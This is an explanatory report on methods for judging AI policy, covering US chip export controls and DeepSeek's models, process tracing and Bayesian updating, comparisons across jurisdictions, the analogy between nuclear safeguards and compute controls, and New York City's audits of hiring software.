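The October 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia therefore had to reduce only one, and it chose the link speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that the H800's link speed was cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives 300 instead of 400, but both figures are well below the legal limit of 600.

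The $5.6 million is the notional cost of renting chips for the official training of V3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts 2.788 million hours of H800 time and assumes a price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

Pre-training accounts for 2.664 million of those hours. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The technical report's breakdown includes post-training, although CSIS states that the figure omits it. The figure does omit earlier research and trial runs, and the cost of buying the chips. CSIS cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm, that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers with AI chips.

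SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, also claimed that the two companies had at least 10,000 H100s, which nobody could legally sell to China. DeepSeek would have a motive to hide such chips. CSIS still thinks DeepSeek probably used H800s for V3, because many of the model's design features suit chips with slow links.

DeepSeek has publicly described its chip supply at least twice. In July 2024, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The interview came after the release of DeepSeek's earlier V2 model, according to MR Online, which translated it, and months before V3 became evidence in a debate about the controls. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues wrote that the network they built for V3 could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" the company deployed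 just over 2,000.

DeepSeek also suffered outages after R1's release and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks. CSIS and Miller think a shortage of computing power is more likely, but neither has direct evidence of it.

### Later models and the rules of 2026

DeepSeek's later papers still describe a gap in computing power. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model has narrower general knowledge than the best closed models and attributes this to "fewer total training FLOPs". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the strongest V4 model did slightly worse on reasoning tests than the best American models it was compared with, which the company interprets as a lag of about three to six months.

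The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives a rough idea of how much DeepSeek has scaled up. Both models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so N counts only the active ones:

V3: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V4: 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

By this estimate, which leaves out post-training, compute roughly tripled between the two models. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold in a year. DeepSeek may have been short of chips, or may have preferred to use its computing power for research and serving users.

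The size of the lag helps test predictions from early 2025, when RAND and CSIS both expected the controls to have more effect over time. CSIS judged DeepSeek's models at that point broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, a lag of roughly half a year. A lag of three to six months in 2026 gives no sign that the gap has widened. But the 2026 figure is DeepSeek's own, covers only reasoning, and excludes any stronger models that American companies had not released.

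The V4 results also don't show how well strict controls would have worked, since Washington loosened them in the meantime. According to Asia Society, the US government again allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200. Supporters of the change argued that the chips were outdated and that selling them would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that one technique for speeding up the model worked on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. This shows that DeepSeek was preparing for domestic hardware, but not that it had trained V4 on such hardware.

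Beijing's own limits on H200 imports complicate the evidence further. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had not sold them any chips, according to a later Brookings commentary. If a Chinese developer lacks Nvidia chips in 2026, the cause may therefore be Washington's controls, Beijing's limits or both.

### Process tracing and its four tests

If the controls were meant to stop every Chinese company from building a model close to the frontier, V3 is enough to show that they failed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) draws this conclusion from V3, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. But the controls may still have delayed such a model, and V3's existence can't show whether they did.

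To test a claim about delay, Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen's *Process-Tracing Methods* (2013) recommends breaking the causal mechanism into steps and asking what evidence each should leave. For the claim that the controls slowed China substantially, the steps might be:

1. The controls left DeepSeek with fewer or worse chips than it would otherwise have had.
2. The shortage limited its experiments, its training runs or the service it could offer.
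3. Its models were weaker or came out later as a result.
4. Enough other developers had the same experience to slow China as a whole.

We could have good evidence for step 1 and still not know whether the other three steps hold. That evidence would also fit Brookings' argument that DeepSeek improved because it was short of chips.

In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests by asking two questions. How likely is the evidence if the explanation is true? And how likely is it if the explanation is false? These illustrative probabilities show how the tests differ:

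| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio if found | Likelihood ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.7 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 48 | 0.05 |

Failing a hoop test seriously weakens an explanation, but passing one adds little support. Finding smoking-gun evidence strongly confirms an explanation, but not finding it means little. The last column applies only if the investigator has looked where the evidence ought to be.

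The low number of chip-hours used to train V3 is weak, "straw in the wind" evidence about the controls, because it was fairly likely whether they worked or not. V3 took about one-eleventh as many chip-hours as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, but Llama uses all its parameters for every token, whereas V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's published design and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million reported. The reported figure therefore fits what engineers already knew about training, and can be explained without a sudden advance that only scarcity could have produced.

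The claim that DeepSeek trained V3 despite a working ban on chips like the H800 faces a hoop test, a condition it must meet to be true. The ban must have been in force when DeepSeek obtained the chips. Nvidia could lawfully sell H800s to China until October 2023, so the claim fails if DeepSeek bought them before then. V3 would then be evidence about the October 2022 rules but provide almost none about the stricter rules that followed. A purchase record from 2024 would reverse this conclusion.

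The paper by Zhao and colleagues comes close to a smoking gun for the narrower claim that the controls changed how DeepSeek built V3. The engineers state that Nvidia had reduced the H800's link speed "for regulatory compliance". In training, they avoided tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations within a layer across several chips, because the slower links made it inefficient. They also added eight network cards to each eight-chip server to compensate. They would have had little reason to give this account if the controls had made no difference.

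Another design choice is weaker evidence of the controls' effect. V3 contains 256 specialised sub-networks and sends each token to eight of them. The engineers kept these eight on at most four servers, which limited traffic over the relatively slow connections between servers. But those connections would also be slower than the links inside a server of unrestricted H100s, so the same design could have made sense without the controls.

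The paper's remark about "policy and regulatory constraints" is strong evidence that rules limited the size of the cluster, but it does not name the rules or show that DeepSeek would have bought 16,384 chips without them. That number was the network's theoretical capacity, and a company may well build a network with room to grow.

Some Chinese media have reported that DeepSeek trained R1 on banned H100s. Complete, authenticated hardware logs would be a **doubly decisive** test of that report, because they would almost certainly list H100s if it is true and would not list them if it is false. No such logs are public. The answer matters for policy because smuggled chips would point to weak enforcement, while lawfully bought H800s would point to a badly drafted rule.

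In *Process Tracing* (2015), Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel advise researchers to consider a source's possible motives. Liang might have exaggerated the chip shortage to make his engineers' work look more impressive or to attract government support. He also had reasons to play it down, since customers and recruits may avoid a company that can't get hardware. His complaint is therefore useful evidence, though weaker than the details in his engineers' paper.

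### Updating on the evidence

Van Evera's four tests are points on a continuous scale of evidential strength. *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference* (2022), by Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, dispenses with the categories and applies Bayes' rule directly:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. For example, one hypothesis is that the controls had slowed China substantially by January 2025, meaning they had delayed its best models by at least six months. The rival is that they caused a shorter delay, no delay or faster progress. An evaluator who finds the two equally plausible starts with prior odds of 1.

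The first clue is a strong, cheap Chinese model. An evaluator might put its probability at 0.5 if the controls slowed China substantially and 0.6 if they did not. The second clue is a leading Chinese developer's complaint that it can't get enough chips. The evaluator might put the probability of that complaint at 0.8 if the controls slowed China substantially and 0.3 if they did not. All four numbers are illustrative.

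posterior odds = 1 × (0.5 / 0.6) × (0.8 / 0.3) = 1 × 0.83 × 2.67 ≈ 2.2

probability = 2.2 / (1 + 2.2) ≈ 69%

V3 lowers the probability slightly, from 50% to about 45%, and the complaint then raises it to 69%. Someone who reads only about the cheap model and someone who reads only the interview will update in opposite directions. But 69% is far from certainty, and other reasonable judgements give quite different answers:

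| Change to the example | Posterior odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 69% |
| Prior probability of 20% | 0.56 | 36% |
| Prior probability of 80% | 8.9 | 90% |
| Complaint more likely without a substantial slowdown (0.8 against 0.6) | 1.1 | 53% |
| Strong, cheap model less likely with a substantial slowdown (0.3 against 0.6) | 1.3 | 57% |
| Both of the last two changes | 0.67 | 40% |

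The 0.6 in the fourth row has some support. Miller cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, partly because state-owned firms run their data centres badly. If so, DeepSeek could have been short of chips while the country as a whole had plenty. A similar complaint in 2026 would be even weaker evidence, because Beijing's own import limits could explain it.

The result also depends on the rival explanation. A complaint about chip shortages is strong evidence against the idea that the controls did nothing, but it is also what we would expect if, as Brookings argues, scarcity sped China up. Suppose the complaint has a probability of 0.8 under both hypotheses, and the strong, cheap model has a probability of 0.5 if the controls slowed China and 0.7 if they sped it up. Starting from even odds, the posterior odds that the controls slowed China are 1 × (0.5 / 0.7) × (0.8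 / 0.8) ≈ 0.71, a probability of about 42%. The complaint does not help us choose between these two explanations, though many people have cited it as if it did.

We can multiply the ratios only if the clues are independent under each hypothesis. Suppose Liang complains about chips in a second interview. Treating this as a new clue of equal strength would raise the odds from 2.2 to 5.9 and the probability from 69% to 86%. But a founder who has said something once will probably say it again, whether or not it is true. If the chance of a second complaint, given the first, is 0.95 under one hypothesis and 0.85 under the other, the second complaint multiplies the odds by only 1.1, and the probability rises to 71%. Much of the commentary on DeepSeek repeats the same quotation from July 2024, which should count as one clue.

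### Combining the case with statistics

Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs developed a way to combine statistical comparisons and evidence from individual cases in one calculation, first in *Mixing Methods* (2015) and later in the book *Integrated Inferences* (2023). They classify cases by how each would turn out with and without the supposed cause. Some Chinese developers may trail the American frontier only because of the controls, while others would trail anyway. Of those that keep up, some would do so anyway, and some may keep up only because scarcity made them more efficient. Nobody can observe a developer's type directly, because we can't see what would have happened otherwise. Statistical comparisons help estimate how common each type is, and clues from a developer's case help identify its type.

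In a made-up example, a study finds that 60% of developers under the controls fall at least six months behind, compared with 40% of similar developers outside them. If the controls never help a developer keep up, 40% of the controlled developers would have trailed anyway and another 20% trail because of the controls. So if a controlled developer trails, the chance that the controls are responsible is 20/60, or one in three.

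An investigator now finds a memo showing that the developer cut short a training run because its chips had not arrived. If such a memo turns up at 60% of the developers that trail because of the controls and 20% of those that would trail anyway, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds that the controls caused the lag rise to 1.5, and the probability to 60%.

Brookings' argument changes the initial probability. Suppose 10% of developers keep up only because the controls made them more efficient. For the overall difference to remain 20 points, the controls must be holding back 30%. The initial probability that the controls held back a developer that trails is then 30/60, or one half, and the memo raises it to 75%. A modest average effect can therefore conceal a mixture of large harms and gains.

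A single case can also change the estimate for the whole group, though not by much. Suppose it is equally likely that the controls caused 20% or 60% of the trailing developers to fall behind. The probability of finding the memo at a randomly chosen trailing developer is 0.28 if the share is 20% (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) and 0.44 if it is 60% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2). Finding it there raises the probability of the higher share from 50% to 61%. Finding similar memos at four randomly chosen developers would raise it to 86%.

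No study provides the proportions this calculation needs, because there are too few developers and none of the Chinese ones is clearly free of the controls. Existing statistical studies give only a rough starting point. The rise in research after the 2007 product controls makes Brookings' explanation more plausible, while the shrinking revenue of firms on the Entity List makes it less plausible. The estimate for US chip exports is compatible with anything from a large fall to none, so it can't justify strong prior confidence that the controls cut China's supply. An evaluator would also have to judge how far findings about importers in 2007 or an average listed firm apply to a well-funded AI laboratory.

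### Objections to the method

Critics object that the likelihoods are subjective. Too few countries have faced chip controls for anyone to count how often a strong, cheap model appears under them, so analysts can choose numbers that support the conclusion they already prefer. In a 2017 article on process tracing, Fairfield and Charman accept that researchers can't specify such probabilities unambiguously, but argue that writing them down is still useful because it shows where people disagree. In the DeepSeek debate, an important disagreement is over how likely V3 would have been without controls. Someone who argues only in words relies on the same judgement but can leave it unstated. When reasonable changes move the answer from 36% to 90%, as they do here, an evaluator should report the whole range.

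Hindsight is a related problem. Few people predicted that a Chinese company would be the one to build V3, and CSIS itself calls that a surprise, but once the model existed, it was easy to say that anyone following the trends should have expected it. Fairfield and Charman reply that evidence supports a hypothesis equally strongly whichever of the two someone learns of first. This is logically correct, but people who know a result tend to overestimate how likely it was. Evaluators can guard against this by recording their likelihoods before the next model comes out. The predictions that the controls would have a growing effect are useful because CSIS and RAND published them more than a year before V4.

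DeepSeek is also famous because it succeeded. Suppose China has 20 serious developers, each with a 5% chance of building a model like V3 if the controls work and a 10% chance if they don't. If an evaluator picks one at random and finds that it has built such a model, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, which is fair evidence against the controls. But people would have noticed whichever developer succeeded, so the relevant chance is that at least one of the 20 does. That chance is 64% if the controls work and 88% if they don't, a ratio of 0.73, which is weaker evidence. An evaluator who ignores this selection will overstate how much V3 counts against the controls.

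The choice of DeepSeek as a case matters a great deal for claims about China as a whole, but less for explaining what happened inside DeepSeek, because that question concerns only one company. Bennett and Checkel recommend asking whether a case was an especially easy or hard one for the explanation. DeepSeek's parent had bought more than 10,000 advanced chips before the controls, so it was among the Chinese companies best placed to withstand them. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence of how a start-up founded in 2024 would have fared, and comparing several developers would be a better guide.

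Finally, an evaluator who finds a 69% probability that the controls slowed China by at least six months still doesn't know whether the delay was seven months or three years. The evaluator can compare narrower hypotheses, such as delays of under six months, six to 18 months and longer, but the available clues barely distinguish between the last two. A memo cutting short a training run would be about as likely in either case. Yet the length of a delay can matter more than whether there was one. Another Brookings commentary discusses the view that decisions about chip controls depend largely on how soon superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives. On that view, a delay of a few months may be very valuable if superintelligence is close, and hardly worth the lost sales if AI progress is about to level off.

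## Comparing jurisdictions and drawing on historical analogies

A case study can explain what happened to one company or country, but governments also want to know whether a rule that seemed to work in one place would work in another. Evaluators try to find out by comparing jurisdictions with different rules or by studying how older laws worked for other technologies. Either way, they have only a handful of cases, so the conclusion depends heavily on which ones they choose.

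### Mill's methods

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described two ways to find a cause by comparing cases. The method of agreement takes cases with the same result and looks for the one condition they share. The method of difference takes two cases with different results and looks for the one condition that differs. Here are three invented jurisdictions:

| Jurisdiction | Law requiring incident reports | Public testing institute | Large home developers | Companies disclose incidents promptly |
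|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | Yes | No |

A and B both get prompt disclosure, and the reporting law is the only condition they share. C has the same conditions as B except for the law, and it does not get prompt disclosure. By both methods, the law therefore appears to be the cause.

Mill thought his methods of comparison unsuitable for politics, because no two countries are alike in all respects but one. The EU has binding rules for general-purpose models and the UK relies on voluntary testing, but it is hard to isolate the effect of the binding rules by comparing them. The two also differ in market size and regulators' powers, and the large developers sell much the same models in both.

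The sociologist Stanley Lieberson objected more broadly in *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991) that Mill's methods work only if the table lists every relevant cause, each cause acts separately, and a cause always produces its result. He used the example of road accidents. Drunk driving makes a crash more likely, but most drunk drivers get home safely and some sober ones crash, so someone comparing two or three journeys could easily rule out alcohol as a cause.

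Comparing two jurisdictions can also give the wrong impression of a law's effect. Suppose a reporting law raises the chance of prompt disclosure from 40% to 70%. If B has the law and C doesn't, but they are otherwise identical, the chance that B discloses promptly and C does not is only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. There is a 46% chance that both have the same result, which would make the law look useless, and a 12% chance that C does better, which would make it look harmful.

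Mill's method can also wrongly rule out a cause that works only in combination with others. Imagine a fourth jurisdiction, D, which has a reporting law but no testing institute or large developers, and where companies disclose nothing. Mill's method would rule out the law as the cause of disclosure, because D has the law without the result. But the law may work only when the regulator has another way of hearing about an incident, such as its own testers in A or talkative local staff in B. D does show that a reporting law is not always enough, but an evaluator would have to trace what happened inside D to find out why.

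### Combinations of conditions

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in *The Comparative Method* (1987), looks for combinations of conditions instead of single causes. In its simplest form, the researcher codes each condition as present or absent, groups the cases by combination, and simplifies the combinations that occur with the result into a short formula. For jurisdictions A to D, the formula for prompt disclosure would be a reporting law together with either a testing institute or large home developers. Using this formula means assuming that a jurisdiction with all three conditions would also get prompt disclosure, although none of the four has all three.

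QCA needs more cases than AI regulation usually offers. Each added condition doubles the number of possible combinations, so three conditions give 8, four give 16 and six give 64. Researchers typically use between about 10 and 50 cases and only a few conditions. With fewer cases, almost any result will fit. If six jurisdictions fall at random among 16 combinations and a coin toss decides each one's result, there is a 62% chance that no two jurisdictions with the same combination will have different results, and the analysis will appear to explain everything. With 30 jurisdictions, the chance is far below 1%.

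The 27 EU member states are one of the few groups of jurisdictions large enough for qualitative comparative analysis (QCA). They all have to enforce the AI Act, but they have organized enforcement differently. Spain created a central AI agency, while Finland divided the work among existing regulators. QCA could help explain why some states were ready to enforce the Act sooner than others. However, readiness is an administrative result and doesn't show whether anyone is safer.

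### How one comparison chose its cases

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements: American tools for predicting reoffending, oversight of medical devices that use AI by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU AI Act, inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UK's AI Security Institute, and the voluntary commitments of leading developers. Each case had to be an AI governance arrangement operating in 2026, have enough primary documents for an assessment, and add variety in level of government, AI capability, institutional design or policy area.

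Rost also considered China but excluded it because he could not read its regulations in Chinese. He excluded financial regulation because it would duplicate the FDA case, the EU's privacy law because it was not specific enough to AI, and self-driving cars because no comprehensive regime exists. These choices are not entirely consistent, because he included the IAEA, which inspects nuclear material and has less to do with AI than the privacy law does. He used it as an analogy but left it out when he looked for a trend. Requiring good documentation also favours arrangements that publish a lot, which could make oversight look more open than it usually is.

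He asked six questions of each case, such as whether outsiders can correct or halt the AI system and whether the people affected can contest decisions. He then rated each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. Ordered by how far the AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers, the five cases other than the IAEA received the following numbers of "strained" or "failing" ratings:

| Case | Strained or failing, out of six |
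|---|---|
| Tools for predicting reoffending | 3 |
| FDA medical devices | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 |
| Voluntary commitments | 6 |

This is weak evidence that oversight gets harder as AI becomes more capable. Shuffling the five totals at random would produce an upward trend at least this clear about 7% of the time, or 25% of the time if the voluntary commitments were excluded. Rost acknowledges that the trend depends heavily on that one case, and that ordering the cases by the age of their institutions would fit about as well. The FDA has regulated since 1906, whereas the voluntary commitments date from 2023. To separate the two explanations, he would need a case that combines very capable AI with strong legal powers, and China might have been one.

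Rost also concludes that the two qualities that suffer most consistently are whether people can accept the reasons for decisions and whether they can contest them. Each was strained or failing in four of the five cases, while accountability and resilience were each strained or failing in three. Rost was the only rater, and if a second rater moved a single case from strained to adequate, part of that difference would disappear. He offers the patterns as hypotheses for others to test. The ratings describe institutions, not outcomes, so the FDA's high ratings are not evidence that its rules prevented more injuries.

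### How an analogy argues

An analogy is an argument that something that happened outside AI will happen in a similar way with AI. To be useful as evidence, it needs a mechanism that operates in both cases, a description of the differences that could stop the mechanism from working, and a prediction that could prove false.

In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) argues that lessons from research on why university students drop out transfer to AI regulation, mainly because both are complex adaptive systems, in which people adjust to the rules and small changes can have large effects. That description also fits fisheries, cities and stock markets, so it gives us little reason to prefer universities as a guide. Paz also makes a more specific comparison between students who choose courses to satisfy regulations instead of to learn and companies that restructure their products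 to avoid regulatory categories. If the comparison holds, developers will build models just below a compute threshold, which a bunching test could disprove if there were enough models.

### Nuclear inspections as a model for compute controls

Nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspections, are a popular model for international limits on AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the similarities. Nuclear material and advanced chips both have civilian and military uses, require large investments and come from a few suppliers, and inspectors can measure both. A bomb and a very capable model each require a large amount of a scarce physical input, so inspectors who track that input should notice when a state diverts it.

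The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. The glossary also estimates how long making one would take, which helps determine how often inspectors must visit. According to a 2025 IAEA report on Iran, the goal for highly enriched uranium is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. For AI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests checks that compute inspectors could make, including chip identifiers, the number of chips, and whether a data centre draws more power than its declared chips should need.

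| | Nuclear safeguards | Compute controls |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | Chips and electrical power |
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | No agreed amount; the EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP |
| Time from diversion to misuse | 7–10 days for plutonium metal, 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium | About 1 month for 10,000 H100 chips to reach the EU threshold, 10 months for 1,000 |
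| Signs of a hidden site | Nuclear traces in environmental samples | Unexplained power use or heat |
| Can a thief copy the product? | No | Yes, it is a computer file |

As the third row of the table shows, eight kilograms of plutonium is a fixed amount, but any number of chips will eventually perform 10^25 operations. A compute regulator would therefore have to decide how many chips a state may hide and for how long. The amount that matters also shrinks as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which is within the range that Epoch AI reports, a limit set at 10,000 chips would have to fall to about 370 after three years to give the same protection.

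The nuclear figures are also less solid than they look. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium is a proxy that reflects budgets as well as physics. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Adopting the lower figure would require about twice as many inspections, and the IAEA is short of money.

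Inspectors who count chips also learn little about how they are used, since the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one. Ansari reports that software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy using signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to evade detection. Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 computing jobs are forbidden training runs and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it will flag 95 forbidden jobs and 495 innocent ones. Meters built into chips would be more direct, but Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to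 switch off their chips if inspectors can't be sure what the chips are doing.

Rost objects that the IAEA's strength comes from counting physical things, whereas a test can show that an AI system has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. This is a serious problem for any treaty that limits capabilities, but less so for one that limits chips, which can be counted. A treaty on chips, however, depends on compute being a good proxy for danger.

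*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more optimistic. It tentatively rates a system for tracking chips as highly reliable because anyone hiding a large number of chips would have to get past at least five layers of checks. If each layer independently missed 30% of violations, only 0.2% would get past all five. But one political decision can disable several layers at once. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors lost access to the affected facilities, and in November the IAEA's Director General was still urging Iran to let them check its enriched uranium.

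Nuclear safeguards inspectors originally concentrated on material that states had declared. After secret nuclear activities were discovered in some of those states, the International Atomic Energy Agency began a programme in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. A compute regulator that visited only declared data centres could similarly miss undeclared ones.

Nuclear safeguards also provide little evidence about outcomes. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites, but in its glossary it calls the deterrent effect of inspections "essentially non-quantifiable". Nobody knows how many states would have built nuclear weapons without inspections, so the IAEA's record is not proof that inspections would make AI safer.

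A trial could test whether the analogy holds for detection. If inspectors can track chips as they track uranium, then in a country that gives them full access, they should be able to account for nearly every advanced chip that manufacturers' records show it received. If the country had bought 100,000 H100s and inspectors could not find 10,000 of them, the missing chips could be used to train a model that reaches the EU threshold in about a month.

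Other analogies lead to different policies. Banks must verify their customers' identities, and Ansari describes proposals to apply similar rules to cloud providers. Developers might evade such rules by splitting a training run between providers, as some people split bank transfers to stay below a reporting limit. But banking rules work through intermediaries, and a company that owns its data centre doesn't need a cloud provider. Advocates will prefer the analogy that supports the policy they already want, such as nuclear for inspections or banking for lighter rules, so it helps to ask which alternatives they considered.

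### Rules that outlived their proxies

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, collects cases in which a law relied on a proxy that stopped serving the law's purpose. It distinguishes rules that cover too much from rules that cover too little. In 2011, for example, Nevada defined self-driving cars so broadly that the law covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, and legislators had to replace the definition.

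The case closest to compute thresholds is the US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. The government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and kept raising the limit as ordinary computers improved:

| Year | Limit (MTOPS) |
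|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

The limit rose about 436-fold in nine years, roughly doubling every year. Before each increase, American companies could not freely sell machines that foreign competitors already offered. By the late 1990s, buyers could also link many ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, and no limit on individual machines could prevent this. The government still kept the MTOPS measure until 2006, which the Institute counts as nearly seven years of badly designed controls.

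The Institute expects compute thresholds to cover a growing number of harmless models as computing gets cheaper, and to miss a growing number of dangerous ones as training methods improve. It cites one image-classification task for which the cost of training a model fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. It makes the same prediction for chip controls.

The supercomputer case applies differently to the EU threshold and the chip controls. The EU threshold counts all the operations in a training run, so a developer can't avoid it by using many small machines. Clustering is a good argument against chip controls based only on the speed of each chip, and American officials had to revise the chip rules for a similar reason in October 2023. Better training methods are the more relevant danger for the EU threshold, but they had no close counterpart in the MTOPS case. If the Institute is right, models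 trained with less than 10^25 FLOP should soon match today's most capable models on independent tests of dangerous abilities. If those models remain far behind for several years, the threshold will have lasted better than the analogy suggests.

The Institute recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule often and updating it quickly. It concedes that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses help, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. "Escaping AI's Measurement Trap" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026) makes a related proposal, that regulators build in ways to notice when their own measures are becoming unreliable.

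### Why failures and famous laws mislead

All of the Institute's main historical cases are rules that went wrong. They are useful for learning how proxies fail, but they can't support its claim that rules for new technologies are "often" badly specified, because the Institute did not count the rules that worked.

Suppose a country has 100 technology laws, of which 20 failed, and that 18 of the 20 failures and 72 of the 80 successes used a numerical proxy. The failure rate is then 20% both for laws with a proxy (18 of 90) and for laws without one (2 of 10). An evaluator who studied only the failures would wrongly blame the proxy. The Institute itself describes speed limits as a crude but worthwhile proxy for safe driving.

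Famous laws are misleading for a different reason. A law usually becomes famous because it had a dramatic effect or provoked a long dispute, while laws that worked quietly or changed nothing attract few researchers. A sample of famous laws will therefore exaggerate how much regulation helps or harms. To avoid both problems, an evaluator could list all the laws of a certain kind, such as every export control based on a technical limit since 1980, and choose from the list without looking at their outcomes.

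### Borrowing a statistical result

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the law led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Opponents of AI regulation can cite these estimates as a warning that regulation could reduce innovation.

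Even if both estimates are right, using them to predict the effects of the AI Act relies on analogy. The large sample reduces uncertainty about what happened to apps, but it doesn't show that AI companies will respond in the same way. The estimates may also be wrong, because developers sell the same apps worldwide, which left no obvious unaffected group for comparison.

In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie explain when a measure that worked in one place can be expected to work in another, the problem of external validity. The measure must be able to work in the same way in the new setting, and the other conditions it relies on, which they call support factors, must be present there. They describe a nutrition programme that taught mothers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu how to feed their children better. A similar programme in Bangladesh did little, partly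 because in many families there the father did the shopping and the mother-in-law controlled the food.

The GDPR probably drove out products that earned less than the fixed cost of complying. The support factors for this mechanism would include many developers close to breaking even, and rules that apply to them whatever their size. If compliance costs €5,000, a hobbyist whose app earns €2,000 a year will withdraw it. If a developer spends €300 million training a model and €5 million complying with the AI Act, compliance adds less than 2% to the cost. The support factors are largely missing for developers of that size, so the GDPR result gives little reason to expect leading developers to abandon Europe.

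They may well be present among small companies that sell high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. If the analogy holds, then around December 2027, when most of the high-risk rules start to apply, these companies should withdraw more products and launch fewer than suppliers of similar software outside that category. Researchers would need to start counting both groups' products well before then, because some suppliers will probably leave the market before the rules apply.

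## Compliance checks and incident records

Regulators can often check whether companies obey a rule years before anyone can measure its effect on harm, and they can count known failures. But companies largely decide what information goes into both the compliance checks and the failure counts. New York City's law on hiring software, which took effect in July 2023, illustrates the problem. Employers published few documents under the law, and several teams have examined them.

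### What Local Law 144 requires

Many employers use software that scores or ranks job applicants. Under Local Law 144, an employer in New York City may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias and repeats the audit every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains these requirements in its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

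The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants:

impact ratio for women = (40/100) / (50/100) = 0.8

US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can comply by publishing that result, though it may be breaking other laws. Legislators hoped that publicity and the risk of lawsuits would push employers towards fairer tools.

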